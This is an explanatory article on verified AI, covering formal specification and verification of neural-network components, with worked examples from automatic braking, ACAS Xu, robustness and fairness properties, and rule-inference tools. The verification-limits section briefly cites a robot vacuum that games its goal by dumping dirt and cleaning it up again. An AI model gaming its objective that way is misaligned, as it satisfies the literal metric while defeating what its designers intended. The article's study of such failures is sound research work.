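# Verified artificial intelligence: building machine learning systems from formal specifications

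## What is verified AI?

Verified AI is the goal of designing artificial intelligence systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematically stated requirements. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) set out the goal under that name and listed the obstacles to it, and a research programme has developed around that list. Its tools come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with specifying, designing and verifying systems mathematically. Chip designers use formal methods routinely. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have adopted them, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that has been mathematically checked in full against its specification.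 It is far from obvious how much of this applies to a system that contains a neural network, whose behaviour no programmer wrote.

### System, environment and specification

Formal verification needs three inputs. S is a mathematical model of the system, which may be a program, a circuit, or a car together with its software. E is a model of the environment, meaning whatever surrounds the system and acts on it. Φ is the formal specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The question is then whether

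S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

where ∥ means that S and E run together and ⊨ means "satisfies". A verifier is a program that tries to settle this. It returns yes, in some tools with a certificate that supports the answer, or it returns no, usually with a counterexample: a particular execution of the system that breaks Φ. Sometimes it returns nothing useful at all. For systems that mix digital switching with continuous motion the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case.

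Wing's example from ordinary software is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other. Here Φ is the absence of deadlock, a state in which each part waits forever for another. A proof covers every order in which the parts could run, while testing covers only the orders that somebody tried, and there may be too many possible behaviours, even infinitely many, to try them all. A single counterexample shows that the program violates Φ, but passing a test doesn't rule out violations in untested cases. Falsification is similar to testing. It uses Φ to guide a search for behaviour that violates Φ, but finding none doesn't prove that the program satisfies Φ.

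In synthesis, the engineer supplies E and Φ, and an algorithm generates an S that satisfies Φ in E. In his slides, Seshia calls specification the "what", verification the "why" and synthesis the "how". A design process is correct-by-construction if it guarantees that its output meets the specification.

The word "formal" has a broad meaning in this literature. Seshia and colleagues apply it to any technique that uses some aspect of specification, verification or synthesis, including simulation and testing guided by a formal specification. Much of the work on Verified AI is simulation or testing of this kind, which finds failures but doesn't prove their absence.

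Even a real proof is conditional. As Russell and colleagues point out, a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". The assumptions may be false in the world, or the requirement may be the wrong one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can do so by repeatedly dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. They separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A theorem prover cannot establish validity, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to prove the specification against.

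### Neural networks and temporal logic

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a picture, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and passes the result on. To train the network, a program runs it on labelled examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then estimate the network's quality by its error rate on a separate test set. This is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives, divided by the number of test examples. No one writes a definition of what the network should recognise, such as an obstacle. Wing compares the trained network, crudely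 by her own account, to a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write.

Requirements on a moving system usually refer to time, and they can be written in temporal logic. Its two basic operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G p is true of an execution if p holds at every moment, and F p is true if p holds at some moment. The operators can be combined, so G (request → F access) means that every request eventually leads to access. A finite recording can show that an "always" requirement was violated, because the violation happens at a definite time, but it can't show this for an "eventually" requirement with no deadline, because the event might still happen. Engineers working on vehicles therefore tend to add deadlines. Signal temporal logic, a variant for quantities that vary continuously, attaches a time interval to each operator, so F[0,3] (speed =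 0) requires the car to stop within three seconds.

### The braking example

The standard illustration of Verified AI is a car with automatic emergency braking. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) introduced the example, and variants recur throughout the literature. A camera photographs the road ahead, and a neural network, the detector, classifies each picture as containing an obstacle or not. A brake controller uses the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle to set the brakes. The car slows down, which changes the next picture, so the camera, detector, controller, car and road form a closed loop. The requirement is that the distance d to an obstacle ahead is always above 5 metres, written G (d > 5).

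The controller is conventional software. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) analyses a version that computes the time to collision and a warning index that accounts for the braking distance and a driver's reaction time of two seconds. The controller uses these two values to choose between no braking, light braking and maximum braking. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake.

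A rough calculation shows how the parts interact. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the detector first reports the obstacle at 40 metres, the car stops with 15 metres to spare. If the detector misses the obstacle for another half-second, which is ten misses in a row at one picture every twentieth of a second, the car travels 10 metres further, stops 5 metres from the obstacle, and violates the requirement. A single miss adds only about a metre, and the car still meets the requirement. The car's safety therefore depends on when the detector's errors occur and how the rest of the car responds to them, as well as on the error rate.

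Φ, written as G (d > 5), needs further clauses before it is usable. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies it, so it needs a clause about progress. A driver who pulls out 4 metres ahead causes a violation whatever the brakes do, so it also needs a clause about fault. The detector is much harder to specify. A classical statement of its correctness would require a formal definition of how vehicles and pedestrians appear in pictures, which Seshia and colleagues call extremely difficult, if not impossible. Machine learning uses labelled data instead, but these fix the right answer only for a finite set of pictures. The verified AI programme therefore specifies the behaviour of the whole car and derives from that what the detector must get right.

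The difficulty with S is its size. The network's developers can print out every parameter, but the versions used in this example have up to 60 million of them in tens of layers. The input space is larger still. Dreossi and colleagues count 256 to the power of 1000 × 600 × 3 possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits, and the car receives a stream of such pictures. Digital circuits also have large input spaces, and formal methods can handle many of them, but the inputs to a vision system mix discrete and continuous quantities. Some learning systems also keep changing after deployment, so the system in use is no longer the S described in the proof.

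E may be the hardest of the three. It includes other cars, pedestrians, the driver, the weather and the road surface, and at design time nobody knows even how many agents there will be. On a wet road that halves the braking power, the car above needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Verification engineers traditionally handle uncertainty about the environment by assuming it can do anything within broad limits, so that a proof covers the worst case. On a road, the worst case is that another car swerves into yours, so the verifier keeps reporting accidents that no design could prevent. Assigning probabilities to the behaviour of others avoids this, but the probabilities can only be estimated.

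A wrong E can cause problems in practice. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a neural controller that learned to drive in a simulator where the car in front rarely braked hard. Formal verification found crashes that braking would have avoided, and when the researchers set the front car to make emergency stops, sampling produced 3,593 trajectories that ended in a crash. The simulator had also assumed maximal braking power, contrary to the formal specification. The faulty environment model had affected the controller during training, before any proof, and the researchers needed explicit statements of Φ and E to discover the problem.

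One can write down all three inputs for the braking car by simplifying them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) does this with a system from Cai, Fan and Bak. The state consists of the distance d to a stationary obstacle, between 0 and 60, and the speed v, between 0 and 30. In each step of δ = 0.05, the distance becomes d − vδ and the speed becomes v − aδ, where a is the deceleration that the controller commands. A second neural network, trained to generate artificial pictures, replaces the camera. It takes the distance and four small random numbers, drawn afresh at every step, and produces the controller's input image. The requirement is that the car stops before d reaches zero. Proving this is a well-posed but hard mathematical problem. A proof would cover only one parked obstacle and the pictures that the generator can produce. It would not show whether a real camera on a real road produces only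 pictures of that sort.

These difficulties remain even though the tools have improved. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) still opens by discussing the size and complexity of perception networks and environment conditions that change and are hard to measure.

### The programme and its five challenges

Before the white paper, Russell and colleagues called for research on verifying AI systems in an article that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They identified the designer's partial knowledge of the environment as the main difference between AI systems and ordinary software. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in response to a call from a workshop on safety and control for AI, held at Carnegie Mellon University in June 2016. They revised it in October 2017 and July 2020, and published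 a reworked version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*.

The paper divides the problem into five challenges, and the 2022 article attaches three principles to each.

| Challenge | What makes it hard | Principles in the 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Environment modelling | Unknown agents and variables, uncertain human behaviour | Probabilistic models; algorithms that extract from S the assumptions it makes about E; models of people built from actively gathered data |
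| Formal specification | Tasks such as perception resist definition, and data stand in for requirements | Specifications for the whole system; specifications that combine yes-or-no conditions with degrees; inference of specifications from data |
| Modelling learned systems | Millions of parameters, vast input spaces, behaviour that may change in use | Automatic simplification of the network; explanations of its outputs; descriptions of a scene by its objects instead of its pixels |
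| Computational engines | Most verifiers answer yes-or-no questions and need a specification for every component | Random generation of data under formal constraints; numerical analysis over scene descriptions; algorithms that infer contracts for components |
| Correct-by-construction design | No general method builds a learned component from Φ | Formal synthesis of components; learning within precomputed safe limits; runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted fallback |

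The 2020 revision stated five principles, one for each challenge, but it already discussed three approaches under each, and these are essentially the later fifteen principles. Other changes had more substance. The 2020 revision introduced the braking car as its illustration, borrowing it from Dreossi and colleagues, who had worked back from a requirement on the whole car to the pictures on which the detector's mistakes matter, and so did not need to define a pedestrian. The tone on synthesis also became a little more hopeful. The 2020 revision described enforcing properties on a network through the error measure used in training as a largely unsolved problem. The 2022 version listed it among emerging solutions, alongside methods that certify a network's resistance to small changes in its input.

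Seshia's lecture on the programme, *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, continues the emphasis on the environment. In it, Seshia gives particular attention to modelling the world throughout the design cycle and calls for a new generation of design automation tools that would make high assurance routine.

### Correct by construction

The most ambitious part of the programme is modelled on the chip industry, where the term "design automation" comes from. A chip designer describes a circuit at the register-transfer level, as data moving between storage cells under stated rules. Software translates this description in stages into logic gates and wiring, with checks between stages to verify that the new version still does what the old one did. Another route, reactive synthesis, starts from a formula in temporal logic, and an algorithm constructs an implementation that satisfies it. Both routes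 produce evidence of correctness during the design process, rather than after the product is finished.

For machine learning, Seshia and colleagues ask whether one could likewise design a component from scratch so that it provably satisfies a formal specification. They break the task into five parts: designing the dataset, synthesising the model's structure, finding a good set of features (the properties of the input on which the model bases its output), choosing the training algorithm and its settings, and debugging either the model or the specification when synthesis fails. For the braking car, the dataset would need many situations where a missed obstacle leads to a violation, and the network would need a structure that a verifier can handle. Debugging matters because the specification itself may be impossible to meet. If the brakes need 25 metres to stop the car from 20 metres per second,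 no detector can satisfy a requirement to stop within 20 metres, and a synthesis tool should report that the specification is at fault instead of training one detector after another.

Wing also asked, as an open question, whether the desired property could be made a constraint in training so that it holds at deployment, at least for a stated class of data. The analogy with chips is weakest here, because every stage of a chip design has an exact meaning against which a tool can check the next stage, while datasets and half-trained networks have no such meaning. The paper proposing the clean-slate design concedes this, adding that the design presupposes a solution to the specification challenge.

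The 2020 revision of "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" calls correct-by-construction design "perhaps the toughest challenge of all", since a full solution depends on solving the other four challenges first. The paper argues that work on it can start now, however, because components designed with verification in mind might make the other four easier. It also considers it difficult, if not impossible, to synthesise such systems without restrictive assumptions, so it includes runtime assurance in this challenge. The 2022 version cites progress on learning controllers within safe limits, but no provably safe system that learned the whole path from sensor to action. It describes correct-by-construction methods for AI as promising but "in their infancy", and crucially dependent on advances in specification and verification.

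## What can be specified for a learned component?

The braking car's detector can't be checked against a formal definition of a pedestrian, because none exists. Such a definition would have to take all 1.8 million brightness values of a colour picture and be true for a child half hidden by a parked van but false for a child on a poster. A detector programmed by hand would have the same problem. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that if somebody could write down what every stop sign looks like in pixels, a programmer could turn that definition into a detector and nobody would need machine learning. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, develops a logic for stating requirements on classifiers but concedes that some of its basic statements, such as "this picture shows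 a panda", have no mathematical definition.

*No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) separates learned components that perform a mathematically specified task, typically in control, from those whose task has no such specification. For the second group, which includes the obstacle detector, formal analysis can still show whether the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way.

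### Labelled data as a specification

Developers of a detector use labelled pictures in place of a definition. If the data are the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and f is the function that the network computes, they want

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

A formal specification of a component usually has a different form:

for every x: Pre(x) ⇒ Post(f(x))

The precondition Pre defines a set of inputs, often infinite. The postcondition Post is a condition on the output, and ⇒ means "implies". A program that stores the n pictures with their labels and outputs "no obstacle" for any other picture meets the first requirement, but using it in a car would be lethal.

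Developers guard against this with a separate test set, but that supports only a statistical claim. If the detector makes no error on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, developers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. At twenty pictures a second, the car processes 72,000 pictures an hour, so the test result is compatible with about 70 errors an hour. The test also does not measure whether ten errors come in a row, which was enough to violate the 5-metre requirement in the braking example.

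Kawamoto's logic makes the content of such a test exact. Each data set is a "possible world", and a formula is true in that world if the classifier passes the corresponding test on that data set. In this notation, a requirement on missed pedestrians could read

pedestrian ⊃ P(0.95, 1] detected

which means that, among the pictures labelled as showing a pedestrian, the network detects more than 95%. A tester can check this on a finite data set in time proportional to its size. For the infinite population behind the data there is in general no such check, and the tester has to fall back on a sample. The word "pedestrian" in the formula means whatever the people who labelled the pictures took it to mean.

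*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) also counts some guarantees weaker than a plain yes or a counterexample as verification. These include mathematically proven bounds on the answer and, where a proof is too hard, a statistical bound on the error of the claim. Testing works on larger networks but gives no provable guarantees.

### Input-output constraints and ACAS Xu

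Seshia lists the kinds of property one might require of a learned component: input-output relations, robustness, monotonicity, fairness, semantic invariance, coverage and distributional assumptions. The first five constrain the learned function f itself. Coverage concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the network, and distributional assumptions specify which inputs a guarantee applies to.

Input-output relations are the closest to specifications of ordinary software. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which belongs to a family of systems under development by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) describes a version that the FAA was exploring, which consists of 45 neural networks, and analyses one with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The system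 receives seven inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder relative to the drone's heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score.

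One of the properties, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, is:

36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760 and 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.14 and −3.14 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.13 and 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 ⇒ the advisory is "clear of conflict"

It describes an intruder far off to one side or behind, flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. If the intruder is still ahead, its sideways distance is at least 36,000 × sin 0.7, or about 23,000 feet, so the two aircraft will pass more than 6 kilometres apart if both fly straight. If it is behind, they are already separating. A turn would be pointless, and the property forbids one in all of the infinitely many situations in the region.

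Engineers could write this specification because each input is a named physical quantity and geometry determines the right answer in clear cases. Terrier reports a similar analysis of a network that deals with ruptured anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms, but gives no figures. Engineers cannot apply the same reasoning to an individual pixel in a camera image.

Even here, the specification is incomplete. Gopinath and colleagues took three ACAS Xu properties from earlier verification work, and all three require "clear of conflict" in some region. A network that never advised a turn would satisfy all of them. A fuller specification would also need properties that require a turn, and it would still leave out the situations in between, where the right advisory is debatable. Whether aircraft that follow the advisories avoid each other depends on the closed loop of network and aircraft.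 Such properties are also easy to get wrong. Gopinath and colleagues had to publish a corrected version of their paper because the first one misstated all three.

### Local robustness

For perception there is no table of physical quantities, and most research has turned to robustness instead. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's output, and researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. Local robustness rules these out in the neighbourhood of one chosen picture x*:

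for every x: d(x*, x) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x*)

Here d is a distance between pictures, often the largest change in any single brightness value, and ε is the maximum distance allowed. With that measure and a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 lets each value change by up to 0.01 in either direction, independently of the others.

The correct label doesn't appear in this formula, so a detector that outputs "no obstacle" for every picture satisfies it for every x* and every ε. Trained networks can also be robust around a mistake. One network for handwritten digits classified a picture of a 1 as a 2, and Gopinath and colleagues computed a lower and an upper limit for each pixel such that the network gives the same wrong label to every picture within the limits. If the braking car's detector misses a pedestrian at 30 metres, a proof of local robustness for that picture guarantees that it also misses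 the pedestrian in every picture that is similar enough, possibly including the next few from the same camera. The car can't tolerate a run of consecutive misses, and this kind of robustness makes one more likely.

The formula can be repaired by replacing f(x*) with the true label of x*, as Kawamoto does by defining robustness in terms of the correct class. The specification then covers a small region around each labelled picture, which is an improvement on the labelled data alone. But a picture taken on the next street will almost never match one in the data set to within 0.01 in every pixel, so the property does not apply to it, even if training has made the network provably robust. The formula can also be too strong. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the road behind by less than ε in every pixel. The region around that picture then includes a picture of the empty road,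 and the repaired formula requires the detector to report an obstacle in both.

A specification also cannot require robustness everywhere, because only a network that gives every input the same label would satisfy it. Suppose any two pictures within ε of each other must get the same label. A picture of a pedestrian can be changed into a picture of an empty road in steps smaller than ε, so those two pictures must get the same label as well. A usable global requirement therefore has to constrain the scores behind the label, for example by limiting how much a score may change per unit of distance between inputs (a Lipschitz condition). Huang and colleagues list this condition alongside local robustness and two related properties that concern the outputs a network can produce from a given region of inputs. They also note that checking even simple input-output constraints is NP-hard, so the effort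 can grow exponentially with network size in the worst case.

### Monotonicity and fairness

Monotonicity requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Suppose the brake controller in the example were a learned component that computes a braking force b from the distance d and the speed v. One would want

d ≤ d′ and v = v′ ⇒ b(d, v) ≥ b(d′, v′)

so that at the same speed the car never brakes less for a nearer obstacle. An engineer can require this without knowing the correct force for any particular situation, which makes it a cheap specification to write. It is also a weak one. A controller that never brakes satisfies it, and so does one that always brakes a second too late. For the detector it has no obvious use, because there is no pixel that makes a pedestrian more likely the brighter it gets.

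The simplest formula for fairness compares pairs of inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature i, such as sex or race:

xᵢ ≠ xᵢ′ and xⱼ = xⱼ′ for every j ≠ i ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

A counterexample is a pair of people, such as two loan applicants who differ on paper only in sex but get different decisions. A network that does not use feature i satisfies the formula even if it relies on occupation or postcode, from which that feature can often be guessed. A broader version requires that similar people be treated similarly: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then the scores f(x) and f(x′) may differ by at most δ. This resembles robustness, except that d measures how alike two people are in the respects that ought to matter. The formula takes d as given, so people who disagree about fairness will disagree about which d to use.

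The pedestrian detector has no feature i, since no pixel holds a person's age or skin colour. One can instead compare groups statistically. Kawamoto's logic has formulas for this, including one for separation, which requires the classifier's outputs to have the same distribution in each group among inputs with the same true label. For the detector, this means finding children as reliably as adults. A related condition, sufficiency, fixes the output instead and requires a reported pedestrian to be equally likely to be real in either group. Both conditions are tests on a data set whose groups somebody has to label.

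### Lighting and simulated scenes

A robustness property is closer to what engineers care about if it refers to changes that happen on roads. Let T_α be the operation that multiplies all the brightness values in a picture by α. A requirement on lighting is then

for every α between 0.5 and 1.5: f(T_α(x*)) = f(x*)

At α = 0.5, a value of 0.8 drops to 0.4, which is forty times the change allowed by ε = 0.01. However, only α varies, while local robustness lets 1.8 million values vary independently. Seshia calls the general idea semantic invariance and gives geometric transformations as an example. Terrier mentions changes in luminosity as a typical disturbance to analyse. The limits on α need some thought, as they do for any such transformation, because a transformation can change the correct answer, as when turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9.

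Real dusk doesn't multiply every pixel by the same number, because headlamps come on, shadows lengthen, and the camera image becomes noisy. Rain is even harder to specify. Again, the specification doesn't include the correct label, so a detector that misses a pedestrian at noon can still satisfy it by missing the same pedestrian in the evening.

A simulator can supply both the variety and the label. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, regard the formal verification of perception as uncharted territory, mainly because there were no relevant properties to verify, and they propose building the specification from the simulators that developers often use anyway. If g is the program that turns a scene description s into a picture, one can write

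for every scene s: s contains a pedestrian ahead ⇒ f(g(s)) = "obstacle"

This formula does contain the right answer, because the simulator keeps a list of the objects it has placed in the scene, and "pedestrian" means an object of that type on the list. It comes closer than the others to what we want from the detector. But the verifier has to reason about g as well as f, and a proof applies only to images that g can produce. If all the simulated pedestrians walk upright, the specification doesn't cover people on crutches.

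### Mining a specification from behaviour

Specification mining algorithms infer a specification from recordings of a system or other data. In a simple version, the engineer supplies a template with a blank, and the algorithm fills in the strongest value that agrees with all the recordings. For the braking car, if the template is G (d > c) and the smallest distance in 500 recorded drives was 6.2 metres, the algorithm can return any c below 6.2. With a second template, it could find the longest delay between an obstacle appearing and the car starting to brake. The verified AI programme recommends mining for perception components too, on the grounds that a specification often needn't be exact or readable by people to be useful.

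A mined formula describes what happened, which may not be what should happen. If the recorded drivers followed too closely, c will be too small, and if all 500 drives took place on dry roads, the formula may not hold on wet ones. Neural networks can also be analyzed with black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. Gopinath and colleagues discuss one called Anchors, which searches for input conditions sufficient for a given prediction but provides no formal guarantee.

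### Inferring rules from neuron activations

Prophecy, a tool based on a 2019 method, analyzes a network's internal neurons. It applies most directly to networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Once it is fixed which neurons are on, the rest of the computation is linear, and simple conditions on a few neurons may determine the output.

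The example network in the 2019 paper has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer contains the neurons A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ + x₂). The second layer computes C = max(0, 0.5A − 0.2B) and D = max(0, −0.5A + 0.1B), and the outputs are y₁ = C − D and y₂ = D − C. The network chooses class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂. If A is on (positive) and B is off (zero), then C = 0.5A is positive and D is zero, so y₁ is larger than y₂. The rule "A on and B off ⇒ class 1" therefore holds for every input with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The proof requires no labels. "A on" alone isn't sufficient, because the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both switch on A and B, but the network puts them in different classes.

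Nobody can find such rules by hand for a larger network. Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records the state of each neuron in a chosen layer and whether the output has the property of interest. A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about individual neurons. Each path through the tree that leads only to inputs whose outputs have the property becomes a candidate rule. The user can test the rule on fresh data or pass it to a solver, which either proves it for all inputs or finds a counterexample. If the proof fails, the tool adds conditions to the rule and tries again.

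This worked well on ACAS Xu. One rule for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs in the data, and the solver proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes. Rules were also translated into ranges of the original inputs. In one such range, the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, the angles and speeds are also limited, and the advisory should always be "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that properties of this kind were valid and new. The rules also shortened other proofs. The solver took 31 minutes to prove the property given in full above directly, but only seven minutes to prove it in two steps. It took five minutes to prove that a strengthened rule in the fifth layer implies the advisory, and two more to prove that the precondition implies that rule.

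*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a finished version of the tool, with more mixed results. In a network for handwritten digits, a rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training pictures and made no mistakes on the test pictures, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. But the rule concerns the last layer, whose ten neurons match the ten digits, so the proof covered hardly any of the network. For a rule about the digit 2 one layer earlier, the tool took 20 minutes and excluded only six of the nine other digits before the solver ran out of time. Proved rules also vary in how much they cover, because when a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region that the rule has to cover, as a last resort to a single input, where the proof is certain to succeed.

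The paper also applies the method to CLIP, a much larger network from OpenAI that matches pictures with captions, to find rules that predict when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. The main rule for correct answers was right for every training picture it covered, but for only 67% of those in the test set. The corresponding rule for wrong answers was right for 36%. The paper considers these results promising, but the reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly classified pictures and 49 misclassified ones. CLIP was therefore right on about 67% of the test pictures, and the rule does no better than predicting that CLIP is always right. With 263,168 neuron values per picture and fewer than 350 training pictures, a decision tree can easily find a meaningless pattern.

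Even a rule that the solver has proved describes the network as trained, including any mistakes it makes. "These neurons on ⇒ the output is 2" may be a theorem about a region full of badly written 1s. In ACAS Xu, experts could catch such errors because the ranges were in feet and radians. For pictures, users of Prophecy can get something similar by choosing a human-understandable feature as the postcondition instead of a class. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that such rules can serve as a link to high-level requirements. For the braking car, a rule might connect a pattern of neurons with "the pedestrian is partly hidden". An engineer can relate that to a requirement, but someone must first label the pictures in which it is true.

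### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues accept that no formula for a stop sign exists and put a neural network in its place. Let f be the network that drives the car, and train a second network g only to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes

for every x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a specification network and define a small language in which such networks can appear next to ordinary logical conditions. To check the formula, their tool writes out both networks as equations, one for each neuron, and adds the negation of the requirement: g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". A solver then looks for a picture that satisfies all of these constraints. Any such picture is a counterexample, and if none exists, the requirement holds for all pictures.

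The same technique can restrict a property to realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it tends to fail on inputs unlike its training data. Adding the condition that the autoencoder reproduces x to within ε therefore excludes most unrealistic pictures. When Xie and colleagues experimented on handwritten digits without this condition, the counterexamples tended to look like random noise, and none resembled a picture from the data. Adding the condition produced counterexamples that looked like digits, which a developer can learn from.

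Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on digits and German traffic signs. The solver found that the digit networks violated their properties in every task except one, on which it ran out of time. This is unsurprising, since nobody had trained the networks to satisfy those properties. For traffic signs, the tool proved for every network tested that whenever g detects a certain sign, f classifies the picture as that sign. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of 12 neurons each in f and 5 each in g, and the pictures measured 16 by 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution explains the success. However, the requirement also holds for every f if g never detects the sign, so a proof of this form means little until someone has measured how often g recognises the sign.

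The method's weakness is that g is itself an unverified network. If g misclassifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the solver reports a counterexample and the developer may change a driving network that was right. If g misses a sign, the requirement places no constraint on f for that picture, so the car can drive past the sign without violating the specification. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. This helps to the extent that the two networks fail on different pictures. If each misses 2% of stop signs and the failures are independent, both miss the same sign once in 2,500 cases, but the rate could be as high as once in 50 if both learned from photographs taken in good weather and fail on the same snow-covered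 signs.

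## Can a component's specification be derived from the safety of the whole system?

None of these properties defines an obstacle in pixels, and the main proposal of the verified AI programme is to specify the behaviour of the whole car instead. The 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggested that a formal specification of the learned component "may be unnecessary". A requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write and doesn't refer to any machine learning component. A mined specification would be enough for testing the component.

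The more demanding 2022 version also starts from a system-level specification, a requirement on the behaviour of the whole system, but uses it to derive constraints on the inputs and outputs of the learned component. These constraints become the component's specification. Developers need such a specification because they can't check a single picture against "the car never comes within 5 metres of an obstacle".

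For the braking car, the derivation is short if the brakes always work as in the rough calculation above. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop. It must come to rest more than 5 metres from the obstacle, so the detector has to report the obstacle while

d > v²/16 + 5

and keep reporting it until the car has stopped. The limit is about 11 metres at 10 metres per second, 30 metres at 20, and 61 metres at 30. If the car never exceeds 30 metres per second, a detector that misses everything beyond 65 metres can still be good enough. The formula contains no description of a pedestrian, but d is a distance on the road, and whoever tests the detector has to know it for every picture.

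### Signal temporal logic and its margin

Deriving a component's specification in a real system takes more than one line of algebra, and the requirement has to be in a form that a tool can process. Dreossi and colleagues use signal temporal logic. Its formulas start from conditions on measured quantities, such as d > 2, and combine them with "not", "and" and "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some time between a and b, and that φ holds until then. F ("eventually") and G ("always") can be defined from "until" and "not".

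The logic also has a quantitative reading, which assigns a number to each recorded execution, or trace. This number is usually called robustness, but "margin" avoids confusion with a network's robustness to small changes in an image. The margin of d ≥ c at a moment is d − c. "Not" reverses the sign of a margin, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. Over an interval, "always" takes the smallest margin and "eventually" takes the largest.

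Suppose the requirement is to keep at least 2 metres away at all times, G (d ≥ 2), and the recorded distances are 10, 6, 3.1 and 2.4 metres. These exceed 2 metres by 8, 4, 1.1 and 0.4 metres, and the margin of the trace is the smallest of these differences, 0.4. If the last distance had been 1.7 metres, the margin would have been −0.3. A trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative.

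This gives a falsification tool a direction to search in. A drive with a margin of 0.4 is closer to failure than one with a margin of 3, so the tool varies the first drive in search of a margin below zero. A yes-or-no result would be the same for both drives. However, the margin depends only on the worst moment of a drive, and when a formula combines a distance with a speed, which of their margins is smaller may depend on whether the engineer uses metres or kilometres.

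### Searching only where the detector matters

Most of the pictures that the braking car can receive make no difference to its safety. At walking pace the car stops in time even if the detector reports the obstacle late, and if the car is fast and already too close, a perfect detector can't help. Compositional falsification, the method of Dreossi and colleagues, concentrates on the cases in between. One tool analyses the car, another analyses the detector, and they exchange results:

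1. Replace the detector with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the car from many starting speeds and distances, and record the set U⁺ of starting conditions from which it meets the requirement.
2. Do the same with a detector that is always wrong, which gives a set U⁻.
3. Take the conditions that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. In this region of uncertainty, the car is safe with the perfect detector and unsafe with the useless one.
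4. Generate pictures that belong to this region and find some that the real detector misclassifies.
5. Simulate the car with the real detector on those pictures. If it violates the requirement, the tool has found a counterexample for the actual system.

The first three steps don't involve any pictures.

In their main study, the car has a radar with a range of 30 metres. The camera matters only beyond that range, where a detection puts the braking system into a warning mode. The obstacle is a stationary car, the starting speed is between 0 and 40 miles per hour, and the starting distance is between 0 and 60 metres. The requirement, G (d > 0), is weaker than the one above because it only rules out a collision.

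For the fourth step, the researchers placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran 1,000 evenly spread combinations through AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on a large public collection of photographs, and interpolated between the results to approximate each network with less computation. On 300 random test cases, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3% of the time. The AlexNet approximation was still accurate enough to show that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and to recognise them in either lane.

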